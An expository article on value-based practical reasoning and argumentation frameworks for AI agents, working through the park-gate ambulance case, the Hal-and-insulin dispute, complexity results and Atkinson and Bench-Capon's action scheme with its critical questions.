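# Value-based practical reasoning in AI agents: choosing actions, following rules and explaining choices

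## Values, goals, norms and arguments

Value-based practical reasoning is a method for AI agents to reason about what to do, rather than about what is true. The agent builds arguments for and against its possible actions, ties each argument to a value such as safety or honesty, and settles conflicts between arguments according to how the values are ranked. The method grew out of research on argumentation and law in the early 2000s. *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (Morgan and Wyner, 2025) lists later uses in legal cases, hiring, water policy and military operations. It classes the method as top-down, meaning that designers represent the desired behaviour in a logic and the system reasons over that representation. A bottom-up method, such as supervised learning, learns the behaviour from data and leaves the reasoning implicit. Top-down methods are attractive mainly because a person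 can trace how the agent reached its decision.

### The ambulance at the park gate

Suppose an agent controls the gate of a public park with a rule against vehicles. Someone inside has a heart attack and an ambulance arrives. Should the agent open the gate?

The rule comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who used it in 1958 to argue that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. A car is plainly a vehicle, while roller skates and toy cars are open to argument. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases are easy only because people understand the rule's purpose. His counterexample was a working army truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, finds the truck a slightly unlucky choice, since one can argue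 that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. He prefers cases that the wording clearly covers, such as a surgeon who breaks a ban on drawing blood in the street by operating on an emergency patient there. The ambulance is the same kind of case, because it is certainly a vehicle and the rule as written excludes it, yet hardly anyone thinks it should be kept out.

In *Rules are Made to be Broken*, Bench-Capon and Modgil use the same case to argue against building obedience into a system. If a park enforces its ban with bollards, the designer can prove that no vehicle will ever get in, but the proof holds only as long as the designer's model covers every situation. The model left out the heart attack, so the bollards block the ambulance and reduce the safety of park users, the value the ban was meant to serve.

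An agent that reasons with values would instead form one argument for keeping the gate shut and another for opening it, identify the value behind each, and act on the argument whose value ranks higher. The result depends largely on the purpose of the ban. Fuller mentions two possible purposes, keeping the park quiet and protecting people on foot. If the purpose is quiet, the agent compares quiet with the patient's life and, under any sensible ordering, opens the gate. If the purpose is safety, the same value is behind both arguments, so ranking values cannot decide between them. The designer would then have to define the values more finely, for instance by separating a patient's life from a slight risk to walkers.

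Lawyers disagree about whether opening the gate breaks the rule. The legal scholar Richard Fallon argues that a reasonable person would never have taken the ban to cover an ambulance in an emergency. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No ambulances in the park?*, a post on a blog by law professors, agrees that the ambulance should enter but rejects Fallon's explanation, because a gatekeeper who later told the owner that no vehicles had come in that day would be lying. On this view the exception comes from how people generally give and take instructions and has little to do with the word "vehicle". Bench-Capon and Modgil describe opening the gate as violating the norm. The choice of description makes little difference to someone building the agent, because on all of these accounts the agent has to recognise an unwritten exception. It makes more difference afterwards, when somebody has to decide on a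 penalty.

People without legal training seem to give weight to both a rule's text and its purpose. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida found that both influenced judgments about whether someone had broken a rule, and that the text had the stronger influence overall. Purpose affected people's readings when conditions favoured a spontaneous judgment, and analytic conditions moved them back towards the text. So people may well think an agent was right to open the gate and still say that it broke the rule.

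### Why choices differ from facts

More information would help to settle the park case, because the agent needs to know whether there really is a patient. But information cannot remove the difference between practical reasoning and reasoning about facts, which the philosopher John Searle describes as one of direction of fit. When an agent forms a belief, it tries to fit the belief to the world. There is only one actual world, with one past, so a question of fact has a right answer, and letting one's wishes influence that answer is wishful thinking. When an agent decides what to do, it tries to fit the world to its wishes. Many futures are possible and the agent's action helps to select one, so its wishes are relevant.

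Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, illustrate this with their own trip to a conference in Paris. Trevor wants to fly because it is quickest, while Katie prefers the train because it is much pleasanter. Neither can deny the other's reason, and the losing argument remains a good one whichever way they travel. If they disagreed about whether the trains were running, however, one of them would be wrong. Facts still limit the choice, since Katie cannot take the train if there is a strike.

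Searle argues that even among perfectly rational agents with perfect information and shared standards of rationality, "rational disagreement will still occur", because the agents may hold different values and each set of values may be rationally acceptable. Bench-Capon and Atkinson apply this point to income tax. Two people can agree that a higher rate would reduce inequality and that a lower rate would encourage enterprise, but still vote differently because one cares more about equality and the other about enterprise.

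Courts are a harder test because judges are supposed to follow the law and not their wishes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, point out that the US Supreme Court split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018. Judges may split because they hold different values or because they read the precedents differently, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow for both. In their account, a judge first tries to fit the case to existing law. If the precedents leave the matter open, the judge then draws on values to try to fit the law to what it ought to be.

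If Searle is right, an agent needs an ordering of values as well as good knowledge and logic to choose well, and somebody has to supply that ordering. Bench-Capon and Modgil hold that more than one ordering may be acceptable, but that some are morally unacceptable.

### Value, goal and norm

A value is a purpose or ideal that an action can promote (further) or demote (set back). The standard examples are liberty, equality and fraternity. Bench-Capon and Atkinson warn against confusing a value in this sense with a number that measures the strength or probability of an argument. The warning matters because "value" means such a number in much of computer science.

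A goal is a state of affairs that an agent wants to bring about, keep, end or avoid. In the Paris example, Trevor and Katie share the goal of being in Paris for the conference. They disagree over speed and comfort, which are values that the journey promotes or demotes. Values are also the reasons why agents want their goals.

A norm, or rule, belongs to a group, an institution or a legal system, and it requires, forbids or permits an action. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) distinguishes norms from values in two ways. Norms usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations, whereas a value such as safety applies across all of them. People also rank their values by importance, but ranking is not part of what defines a norm. An agent can reach a goal or break a norm, but it never finishes pursuing a value such as safety. At the park gate, the norm is the ban on vehicles,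 the goal might be to get the patient to hospital, and the values are life and quiet.

The belief-desire-intention model, the best-known model of artificial agents, includes goals but not values in this sense. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed it from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent in this model has beliefs about the world and desires. It works out which desires it could satisfy in the present situation, commits to one or more of them as its intentions, and picks a course of action to carry them out.

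A belief-desire-intention agent usually has a fixed set of desires. Some versions derive the active desires from the current state, but they still draw them from a fixed set of potential ones. A gatekeeper of this kind could report that its desire to keep vehicles out became active when the ambulance arrived. It could not explain why it has that desire, so it has no means of judging that it should set the desire aside this time. Bench-Capon and Atkinson find the same gap in the practical syllogism, a pattern of reasoning about action that goes back to Aristotle. For example, someone is to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get them there, so they will catch the 2.30. The pattern doesn't explain why they want to be in London or how much it matters. Values fill the gap in both cases, and designers can add them to a belief-desire-intention agent without discarding the rest of it.

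### How researchers use these words

The definitions above are tidier than those in the literature. Morgan and Wyner's review examines this most systematically. It was part of the Third International Workshop on Value Engineering in AI (VALE), held with the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bologna in October 2025 (*Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)*, 2025).

Morgan and Wyner got 361 results from searching three databases and went through 38 more papers from two workshops by hand. They kept relevant open-access computer science articles written in English and published in 2000 or later, judging relevance from titles and abstracts. They then answered the same nine questions about each of the remaining 57 articles, including how it defines "value", "goal" and "norm".

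Many of the articles do not define "value". They take the word as given or leave the values as placeholders for others to fill in. Among those that do define it, Morgan and Wyner find a rough consensus on "abstract principles that guide behaviour", a definition broad enough to cover many things besides values. The meaning of "goal" is even less clear. Most authors seem to mean a state of affairs the agent wishes to bring about, but they often leave open whether the agent represents that state or merely takes the best next step by its values and reaches a good state without aiming for it. This matters because an agent with an explicit goal can accept a poor first move for the sake of a better outcome. A follow-up, *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict* (Morgan and Wyner, 2026), defines goals as propositions about the environment that the agent wishes to achieve.

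The review sorts the ways of representing values into four groups, and a few articles fall into more than one:

| Representation | How it works | Articles listed |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | The system's behaviour serves the value, but nothing in the system stands for it | 4 |
| State or object | Each value is an item in a set, and actions or changes of state promote or demote it | 36 |
| Function | A formula takes a possible state or action and returns a number for how well it serves the value | 12 |
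| Numerical | Values appear as numbers | 4 |

A program for allocating school places is an example of the implicit kind. Its designers wanted more equality, but the program contains only conditions, such as whether a pupil has a disability or has passed a grade threshold. It may well produce fairer placements, but it could not cite equality as a reason for them or detect cases where its conditions work against equality. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's method belongs to the largest group, in which values are separate items that an agent can rank.

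Several articles take their values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes ten types: security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity. According to the review, Schwartz found evidence for these types across 16 countries. Some types conflict, such as benevolence and power, while others, such as conformity and security, can go together. Many articles use only a few of the ten, and Morgan and Wyner object that this may lose the relations that made the theory useful for explanation. Two recent frameworks, by Oliva-Felipe and colleagues and by Karanik and colleagues, keep all ten and let related values strengthen or weaken each other. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's experience, a very general list often suits a particular problem badly, and most authors still choose values to fit the problem.

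The review gives a skewed picture of the field. Its search required the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation", so it missed work on the same questions under other names. It also left out frameworks that use preferences without mentioning values. Twenty of the 57 articles come from the two workshops, and the review itself appeared in one of those workshop series. Bench-Capon and Tomasz Zurek each wrote or co-wrote eight of the articles, and Wyner five. Any consensus in the sample therefore partly reflects the views of a small group, which makes the looseness of the definitions more striking. The problem reported most often in the articles is the amount of computation that realistic situations require, followed by doubt about whether a framework works beyond its own examples.

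### Where the method came from

The idea of ranking values to settle an argument is older than its use in computing. In *The New Rhetoric*, the philosopher Chaim Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca argued that the acceptability of an argument depends partly on its audience. Perelman wrote that people who disagree over a decision may give different meanings to the values involved, without anyone having made a logical error. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner brought a similar idea into research on artificial intelligence and law. Programs of the time decided new cases by comparing them with precedents, and had no basis for a decision when the precedents ran out. Berman and Hafner proposed that the program should then identify which social purposes a decision for each side would serve. In a group of old disputes over wild animals, these included protecting the rights of property owners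 and protecting free competition. Trevor Bench-Capon combined the two ideas in a 2002 conference paper and a 2003 journal article. The journal article treats an audience as an ordering of values and builds these orderings into an existing formal theory of argument.

### Arguments that attack each other

Phan Minh Dung published the theory of abstract argumentation frameworks in 1995. A framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. The attacks alone determine which arguments an agent can accept together, whatever the arguments are about.

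Three arguments are enough to show how, with the agent back at the park gate and the ban there to keep the park quiet:

- A: Keep the gate shut, because vehicles spoil the quiet of the park.
- B: Open the gate, because the patient will die without the ambulance.
- C: The patient has already left the park on foot.

A and B attack each other, since the agent cannot do both. C attacks B, because it takes away B's reason. Nothing attacks C.

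A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks another member. Here the empty set, each argument alone, and {A, C} are conflict-free, but {A, B} and {B, C} are not.

A set of arguments is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and, whenever an argument attacks one of its members, some member attacks that argument back. {A} is admissible because B attacks A and A attacks B back. {B} is not admissible because C attacks B and B does not attack C.

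A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The admissible sets here are the empty set, {A}, {C} and {A, C}, so {A, C} is the only preferred extension. The agent accepts that the patient has gone and keeps the gate shut.

Suppose that C turns out to be false and the agent drops it. A and B still attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}. The agent can coherently either open the gate or keep it shut. Dung's more cautious grounded semantics accepts neither argument, which leaves the agent with no basis for a decision while the ambulance waits. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that values are needed here because the framework allows either side of a dilemma and gives no reason to choose one over the other.

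One proposal was for the agent to accept a factual argument only if it appears in every preferred extension, but to accept an argument for an action if it appears in at least one. This correctly shows that the agent has a choice but, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson object, it doesn't justify the choice the agent then makes or provide a way to predict the next choice from earlier ones. Bench-Capon's alternative was to attach a value to each argument and let an attack fail when the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument to that of the argument attacking it. If the audience puts life above quiet, A's attack on B fails and B's attack on A succeeds, so the agent opens the gate.

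## How an ordering of values decides between arguments

Only two arguments matter in the park gate example, so it is easy to see which attack fails. In longer chains of arguments, reordering the values can change the status of an argument several steps away, so an agent needs an exact rule to follow. Bench-Capon's 2003 journal article, *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives one.

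### The definition

A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

- a finite set of arguments
- a record of which argument attacks which, where no argument attacks itself
- a non-empty set of values
- a function, val, that gives each argument exactly one value
- a set of audiences, each of which is an ordering of the values

The arguments and attacks alone form a Dung framework, and the other parts determine which attacks succeed. Argument X **defeats** argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank val(Y) above val(X). An attack therefore always succeeds when the two arguments share a value.

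Under the 2003 definition, an audience can also leave two values unranked, in which case attacks between arguments that promote those values succeed in both directions. In the later version by Bench-Capon and Atkinson, every audience ranks all the values, as in the examples below.

To find out which arguments an audience accepts, one removes the attacks that fail for that audience and treats what is left as an ordinary Dung framework. The preferred extensions of this framework are the preferred extensions for that audience.

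Bench-Capon rules out wishful thinking by giving all factual arguments a value called "fact", which every audience must rank first. So the argument that the patient has already left the park defeats the argument for opening the gate, however highly the audience ranks life.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he collapses into a coma, he reaches the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

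There are four arguments, each resting on life or property:

- A (life): Hal is justified, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives.
- B (property): It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- D (life): Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty.

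D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. Coleman's version stops at C and concludes that Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. Christie added D because he did not want to insist on payment. He reasoned that if Hal would owe nothing when too poor to pay, he should owe nothing even when he can afford it.

Without values, every attack succeeds. Nothing attacks D, so D is accepted. D defeats C, the only attacker of B, so B is accepted too. B then defeats A. The only preferred extension is {B, D}, so Hal was not justified. This result is odd because Christie introduced D to help Hal.

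With values, the outcome depends on which attacks survive:

| Attack | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| D (life) on C (property) | Succeeds | Fails |
| C (property) on B (property) | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B (property) on A (life) | Fails | Succeeds |
| Preferred extension | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |

If life ranks higher, D defeats C, B's only attacker, so B is in. B still attacks A, but the attack fails because A's value ranks higher than B's, so A is also in.

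If property ranks higher, D's attack on C fails, and C and D are both in. C defeats B, which would otherwise have defeated A, so A is in again.

Both audiences therefore agree that Hal was justified but disagree about compensation. D could cause A to be rejected only if D's attack on C and B's attack on A both succeeded. The first requires life to rank above property and the second requires the opposite, so no ordering allows both. Bench-Capon generalises this into a shortcut for finding an argument's status, which is to follow the attacks backwards from it and stop as soon as a value comes up for the second time.

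A speaker can also use the shortcut to see which arguments are worth making. Suppose someone who wants Hal to pay attacks D by saying that poverty is no defence to theft. This argument is based on the value of property, so an audience that puts life first can ignore it, and an audience that puts property first accepts C without it.

An argument based on life has more effect. If the speaker says that Hal endangered Carla's life by using her insulin, this attacks A, the argument that Hal may save his life. Both arguments rest on life, so the attack succeeds for everyone. C attacks the new argument, since Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly, but that attack succeeds only for people who rank property above life. They are now the only people who can accept A. If we add the fact that Carla had plenty of insulin, she was not in danger, and both audiences accept A again.

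An ordering of values can only settle conflicts between the arguments the modeller includes, so the verdict depends heavily on which arguments those are. Bench-Capon's earlier conference paper, *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), models the same dispute with the same facts, two values and method, but with a different set of six arguments, including one about the danger to Carla. In that model, the argument that Hal was justified fails under both orderings, and the argument that he must compensate Carla succeeds under both.

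### Arguments acceptable to some audiences or to all

An argument is **subjectively acceptable** if it is in a preferred extension for at least one audience. It is **objectively acceptable** if it is in every preferred extension for every audience. An argument that no audience can accept is indefensible. In the four-argument version of the insulin case, A and D are objectively acceptable, while B and C are only subjectively acceptable.

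An argument is objectively acceptable if no ordering of the listed values would remove it, given the listed arguments and attacks. "Objectively" is a strong word for this, because a different list can make the same argument indefensible, as the 2002 version shows. The property is still useful because people who disagree about values can agree on such an argument without changing their orderings.

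An argument can have this status even when others attack it. Modgil and Bench-Capon give an example with three arguments in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*. A life-based argument L attacks a property-based argument P1, P1 attacks another property-based argument P2, and P2 attacks L. Without values, the only preferred extension is the empty set, because accepting any one argument means rejecting the one it attacks, which leaves the third free to defeat the first. With values, L is accepted whichever value ranks higher. If life ranks higher, P2's attack on L fails, L defeats P1, and the extension is {L, P2}. If property ranks higher, L's attack on P1 fails, P1 defeats P2, and the extension is {L, P1}.

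An argument can be objectively accepted only when there are fewer values than arguments. If every argument has a value of its own, some audience will rank the attacker's value above all the others and reject the attacked argument. Objective acceptance is therefore most likely in disputes where many arguments rest on a few values.

*Disagree and Commit* (2025) defines degrees of agreement between agents with different value orderings, and a measure of how much each value contributes to their disagreement.

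### Why each audience gets one answer

Bench-Capon proved that if a framework contains no cycle of attacks in which all the arguments share one value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and that extension is not empty.

The first of the proof's two steps assumes that there are no cycles. Some arguments then have no attackers, and the audience accepts them. It rejects and removes every argument they defeat, which leaves further arguments without attackers. By repeating this, the audience accepts or rejects every argument without ever having to choose between alternatives.

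Now suppose there is a cycle. By assumption, its arguments have at least two different values, so at some point an argument with the value the audience ranks lowest in the cycle attacks an argument with a different value. The target's value ranks higher, so the attack fails, which breaks the cycle. The same happens in every cycle, so deleting the failed attacks leaves a framework without cycles, and the first step applies.

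The proof works only if the audience ranks the values in the cycle. If an agent at the park gate does not rank life against quiet, both attacks succeed and the dilemma remains. The same happens if both arguments rest on the same value, such as safety.

Bench-Capon regards a cycle within one value as a sign of faulty reasoning, and says that people should resolve such dilemmas before they make practical arguments. This is hard when facts are uncertain, and he allows cycles between factual arguments as an exception. If one witness says Carla had plenty of insulin and another says she did not, the two arguments attack each other and both have the value "fact". Each ordering of life and property then has two preferred extensions, one for each version of the facts. Bench-Capon counts an argument as fully persuasive only if it is acceptable under every version of the facts and every ordering.

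### How much computation this takes

For a single audience, the procedure in the proof takes a number of steps proportional to the number of attacks, so an agent with a fixed ordering can handle very large frameworks. In Dung's theory, by contrast, deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is hard in general.

Acceptance is harder to compute when the question covers all possible audiences instead of one. Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon proved in 2004 that deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete. One can quickly check whether a given ordering makes the argument acceptable, but no known method always finds such an ordering quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Objective acceptance is co-NP-complete. One ordering that makes the argument unacceptable is enough to show that it is not objectively accepted, but confirming that there is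 no such ordering may take a very long search.

The obvious method is to try every ordering. k values have k! orderings, which is 2 for two values, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) call this method already impractical for ten values, the number of value types in Schwartz's theory.

Their example of a city development project illustrates the search with six arguments, two each about sustainability, economics and traffic. One sustainability argument, *b*, attacks the other, *a*. Because they share a value, this attack succeeds under every ordering, so *a* is acceptable only if an economic argument, *d*, defeats *b*. That requires economics to rank above sustainability. But the other economic argument attacks *d*, and only a traffic argument can defeat that attacker, which requires traffic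 to rank above economics. Of the six possible orderings, only traffic, then economics, then sustainability makes *a* acceptable.

Dunne showed that both questions stay hard even when no more than three arguments share a value and the attacks form a tree, although ordinary Dung frameworks are easy to solve on trees. He conjectured that a limit of two arguments per value would make the questions easy, but Kim and colleagues disproved this by translating 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into frameworks with at most two arguments per value. A suitable ordering exists for such a framework exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

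They also found that both questions are tractable when each value has at most two arguments and the arguments divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. More generally, consider a graph that links two arguments whenever one attacks the other or they share a value. If that graph is close to a tree, in a precise sense, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the framework, however many values there are.

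These results hardly matter for small problems. Bench-Capon expects many disputes to involve two values, in which case the agent runs the easy procedure twice, once for each ordering. The results do matter to a designer who wants to guarantee that an action is acceptable under every ordering of a long list of values. Unless the framework has a convenient structure, checking the few orderings that the people concerned hold is more realistic.

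### What an ordering cannot explain

Citing values would explain very little if values could produce any pattern of successful and failed attacks. In *From Contexts to Values*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) work out which patterns values can produce. They consider attacks that succeed in some contexts and fail in others. For example, a safety argument might defeat a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. They ask whether one fixed assignment of values to arguments, with a separate ordering of those values for each context, could produce exactly the observed pattern.

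An ordering of values can decide which attacks between arguments succeed if the arguments can be sorted into groups, one per value, that meet four conditions. Attacks within a group always succeed. In any one context, all attacks from one group to another succeed or fail together. If two groups attack each other, exactly one side succeeds in each context. Finally, the preferences implied by these outcomes must not be circular.

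Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x, and all three attacks succeed in one context. The three arguments must then share a value, because otherwise the ordering of values would be circular. An attack between arguments that share a value succeeds in every context. So if x's attack on y fails in another context, no assignment of values fits both contexts, even though each is easy to explain by itself.

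Sadowski and Chudziak applied their polynomial-time test to randomly generated frameworks. With three arguments and one context, 55% of the patterns could come from value orderings. With five arguments and two contexts, only 0.003% could. They point out that real disputes are not random, so these percentages don't show how often the method will suit an application. They do show that a value-based account of an agent's behaviour can be tested and found false.

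### Accepting both sides of a conflict

An audience that puts life first accepts both A, that Hal was justified, and B, that infringing property rights is wrong, even though B attacks A. Dung required acceptable sets to be conflict-free to prevent this. Bench-Capon weakens this requirement by counting a set as conflict-free for an audience if every attack inside it fails. Amgoud and Vesic, in *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, object that ignoring attacks on stronger arguments can produce unintended results.

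Bench-Capon and Atkinson reply that this is how practical reasoning should work. Katie can agree that the plane is quicker and still take the train. In the same way, B can remain a good reason against taking the insulin even though Hal's need outweighs it. Their reply works if B is only a reason, but if B is a verdict that Hal acted wrongly, it contradicts A. The framework cannot distinguish these two readings because it does not represent what the arguments mean.

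The problem arises only when an attack is one-way and the attacked argument has the higher value, as when B attacks A. Two arguments for incompatible actions attack each other, so if their values differ, one attack succeeds and the audience accepts only one of the arguments. An audience also can't ignore a factual attack, because fact ranks first.

There are other ways to treat such an attack. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, compare four rules for turning attacks into defeats. Applied to the four arguments about Hal, they give these preferred extensions:

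| Treatment of an attack on a higher-ranked argument | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it (Bench-Capon's rule) | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |
| Reverse it | {A, D} | {A, C} |
| Keep it if it is one-way, otherwise delete it | {B, D} | {B, D} |
| Reverse it, and also keep the original if it is one-way | {A, D} or {B, D} | {A, C} or {B, D} |

Reversal removes the conflict between A and B, and Hal is still justified under both orderings. But it also adds attacks nobody has made, such as one by C on D. The rule that keeps one-way attacks avoids conflict too, but here it makes the ordering irrelevant, and A is rejected under both. So the result that every audience will excuse Hal depends partly on the technical choice of how to treat failed attacks.

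Modgil and Prakken (2011), in *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation*, use the original attacks to decide which sets of arguments are conflict-free, and use defeats only to decide whether an argument is acceptable. No accepted set could then contain both A and B. This seems better for arguments that state beliefs or verdicts, while Bench-Capon's rule suits arguments that state reasons for acting.

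### Arguments that serve several values

The function val gives each argument a single value, but many real arguments serve more than one. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) gives the example of someone who wants to watch a football match to discuss it with friends the next day. This argument serves both enjoyment and social life. If it conflicts with an argument that rests on social life alone, the defeat rule cannot decide between them, because it compares only one value per argument. One could use only the higher of the two values, but Kaci and van der Torre regard such solutions as ad hoc.

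Their own solution is to treat a preference between values as a preference between sets of arguments. "Health matters more than pleasure" could mean that every argument from health ranks above every argument from pleasure. It could also mean only that the best argument from health ranks above every argument from pleasure, or that every argument from health ranks above at least one from pleasure. Once the user chooses a reading, an algorithm ranks the individual arguments, and the usual defeat rule applies to that ranking.

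The results then depend on how the algorithm treats arguments whose values are not mentioned in the stated preferences. In one of Kaci and van der Torre's examples, the only stated preference ranks argument A's value above argument B's. A third argument, C, has an unranked value, and B and C attack each other. If the algorithm places every argument as high as the preferences allow, C outranks B and the agent accepts A and C. If it places every argument as low as possible, B and C are level and the agent accepts only A. Kaci and van der Torre also leave out objective and subjective acceptance, so their method doesn't show what all audiences could agree on.

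A simpler solution is to split the argument. In the Paris example, Bench-Capon and Atkinson use one argument for taking the train because it is comfortable, and another for taking it together because travelling alone is boring. Each argument then has one value, so the original definition works. But two lesser values can never combine to outweigh a greater one, which is a limitation when an agent compares whole plans.

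### Disputes about the ordering itself

So far the ordering has been taken as given, but people also argue about priorities. Modgil's *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009) allows for this with extended argumentation frameworks, in which arguments can attack both other arguments and the attacks between them.

Modgil and Bench-Capon give the example of a weather forecast. The BBC forecasts sunshine in London and CNN forecasts rain, so the two arguments attack each other. One speaker says that the BBC is more trustworthy, which cancels the CNN argument's attack on the BBC argument without disputing CNN's forecast. The other speaker says that statistics show CNN is more accurate, which cancels the BBC argument's attack on the CNN argument. These two claims about the broadcasters contradict each other, so they also attack each other. The second speaker then argues that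 statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct, which cancels the trust claim's attack on the accuracy claim. The accuracy claim is therefore accepted, and so is the forecast of rain.

Value orderings can also be arguments in the same structure. In the insulin case, the argument "life matters more than property" cancels B's attack on A, and the argument "property matters more than life" cancels D's attack on C. These two arguments attack each other. If no further arguments are added, there are two preferred extensions, one for each ordering, and A and D are in both. In general, if the framework includes every possible audience, the objectively acceptable arguments are exactly those in every preferred extension, and the subjectively acceptable ones are those in at least one.

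Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how to translate such a framework back into an ordinary Dung framework. For each attack by X on Y, they add an argument that stands for "X defeats Y". Whatever attacked the original attack now attacks this new argument, so methods developed for Dung frameworks still apply. The number of arguments comparing pairs of values grows only with the square of the number of values. The number of complete orderings grows factorially, and they consider representing all of them impractical for even a moderately large set of values.

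*Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences* (Bernreiter, Dvořák and Woltran, 2022) instead allows each set of arguments to have its own preference relation. Its formalism also covers value-based frameworks.

Extended frameworks let an agent give reasons for its ordering, but those reasons may not resolve a dispute about it. Someone can challenge the preference for statistics over instinct, just as they can challenge the preference for CNN over the BBC, and the dispute then moves up another level. If there are no further arguments and two orderings remain defensible, the agent again has two acceptable positions and must get its ordering from another source.

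## The argument scheme for choosing an action

In the examples so far, the arguments were given, each with a value attached. An agent that has to act must build such arguments from what it knows and find the objections to them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon provide a template for arguments about action, a list of standard challenges to them, and a model of the situation from which a program can derive both the arguments and the challenges.

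### From Walton's scheme to a scheme with values

The template adapts one by the philosopher Douglas Walton, who described common kinds of everyday argument using templates called argumentation schemes. An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, which lasts until somebody raises a critical question that the arguer cannot answer. In Walton's sufficient condition scheme, an agent has a goal, some action is enough to achieve it, and so the agent ought to perform that action. The scheme has four critical questions. Are there other ways to achieve the goal? Is the action possible? Does the agent have other goals to consider? Does the action have other consequences?

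Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, object that Walton's "goal" does not distinguish between an outcome, the part of the outcome the agent wants, and the reason for wanting it. Suppose someone in Liverpool has a friend in London who is about to leave for Australia. They could explain why they are catching the 1.30 train by saying that they want to be in London before 4.30, that they want to see the friend, or that friendship requires it. Each explanation allows different alternatives. If they want to be in London, they could drive. If they want to see the friend, they could say goodbye at Heathrow. If their reason is friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

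The extended scheme therefore has five parts:

- **Circumstances:** the situation is R (the friend is about to emigrate),
- **Action:** so the agent should do A (catch the 1.30 train),
- **New circumstances:** which leads to situation S (being in London at 4.15),
- **Goal:** in which G holds (seeing the friend),
- **Value:** and this promotes V (friendship).

A negative version argues against an action because its outcome would demote a value. In both versions, the value lets the agent compare actions. An agent using Walton's scheme might find a second way to achieve its goal, but the scheme gives it no reason to prefer either one.

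### Seventeen critical questions

Splitting the goal into three also splits Walton's critical questions, and Atkinson and colleagues arrived at sixteen. In 2007, Atkinson and Bench-Capon added a seventeenth, about the behaviour of other agents.

| Target | Critical questions | What settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as stated? Are such circumstances possible? Is the action possible? | Evidence or agreement on terms |
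| The effects of the action | Will the stated consequences follow? Will they include the goal? Are those consequences possible? Is the goal possible? Will other agents do their part? | Evidence or agreement on terms |
| The link from goal to value | Does the goal promote the value? Is the value a legitimate one? | Partly judgment |
| Side effects | Does the action also demote the same value? Does it demote another value? Does it promote another value? | Mostly preferences |
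| Alternatives | Could another action bring about the same consequences, the same goal or the same value? Does this action rule out one that would promote another value? | Mostly preferences |

Atkinson and colleagues distinguish disputes about what is true, what is best and how to represent the problem. The parties can settle disputes about what is true by investigating or by asking somebody with authority on the matter, and disputes about representation by agreeing on their language. They should settle both before they argue about what is best, which depends on their preferences. Governments divide the work similarly when advisers establish the facts and ministers choose between policies.

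The line between what is true and what is best is not always clear. Atkinson and colleagues class side effects under what is best, but whether a drug damages the stomach is a medical fact, and only the importance of the damage is a matter of preference. They class the link from goal to value under what is true, but people who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether equality of outcome or equality of opportunity promotes fairness.

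An agent can make a weaker or stronger challenge, depending on what it believes. *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, gives rules for raising objections. Under these rules, an agent that doesn't know whether the stated circumstances hold can only say that they may not. An agent that believes they are false can deny them and can also say what it thinks is the case.

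The 2006 paper illustrates the questions with three agents choosing a treatment for a patient at risk of blood clots. Kay proposes doing nothing because it is cheap, assuming that the patient's platelets are not very sticky. Jay replies that they are very sticky, so doing nothing would be unsafe, and that aspirin would reduce the clotting. Jay's first point is factual, so it defeats Kay's argument for every audience. Kay then objects that the patient has a history of gastritis, and that aspirin would risk an ulcer unless a protective drug is available. This objection and the argument for aspirin both rest on safety, so the objection also succeeds for every audience. The agents now agree that they should neither do nothing nor give aspirin, so they have no treatment to give. But El, the third agent, believes that the protective drug is available, and can restore the argument for aspirin by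 denying Kay's assumption that it is not. The facts settled the choice, so no agent had to rank cost against safety.

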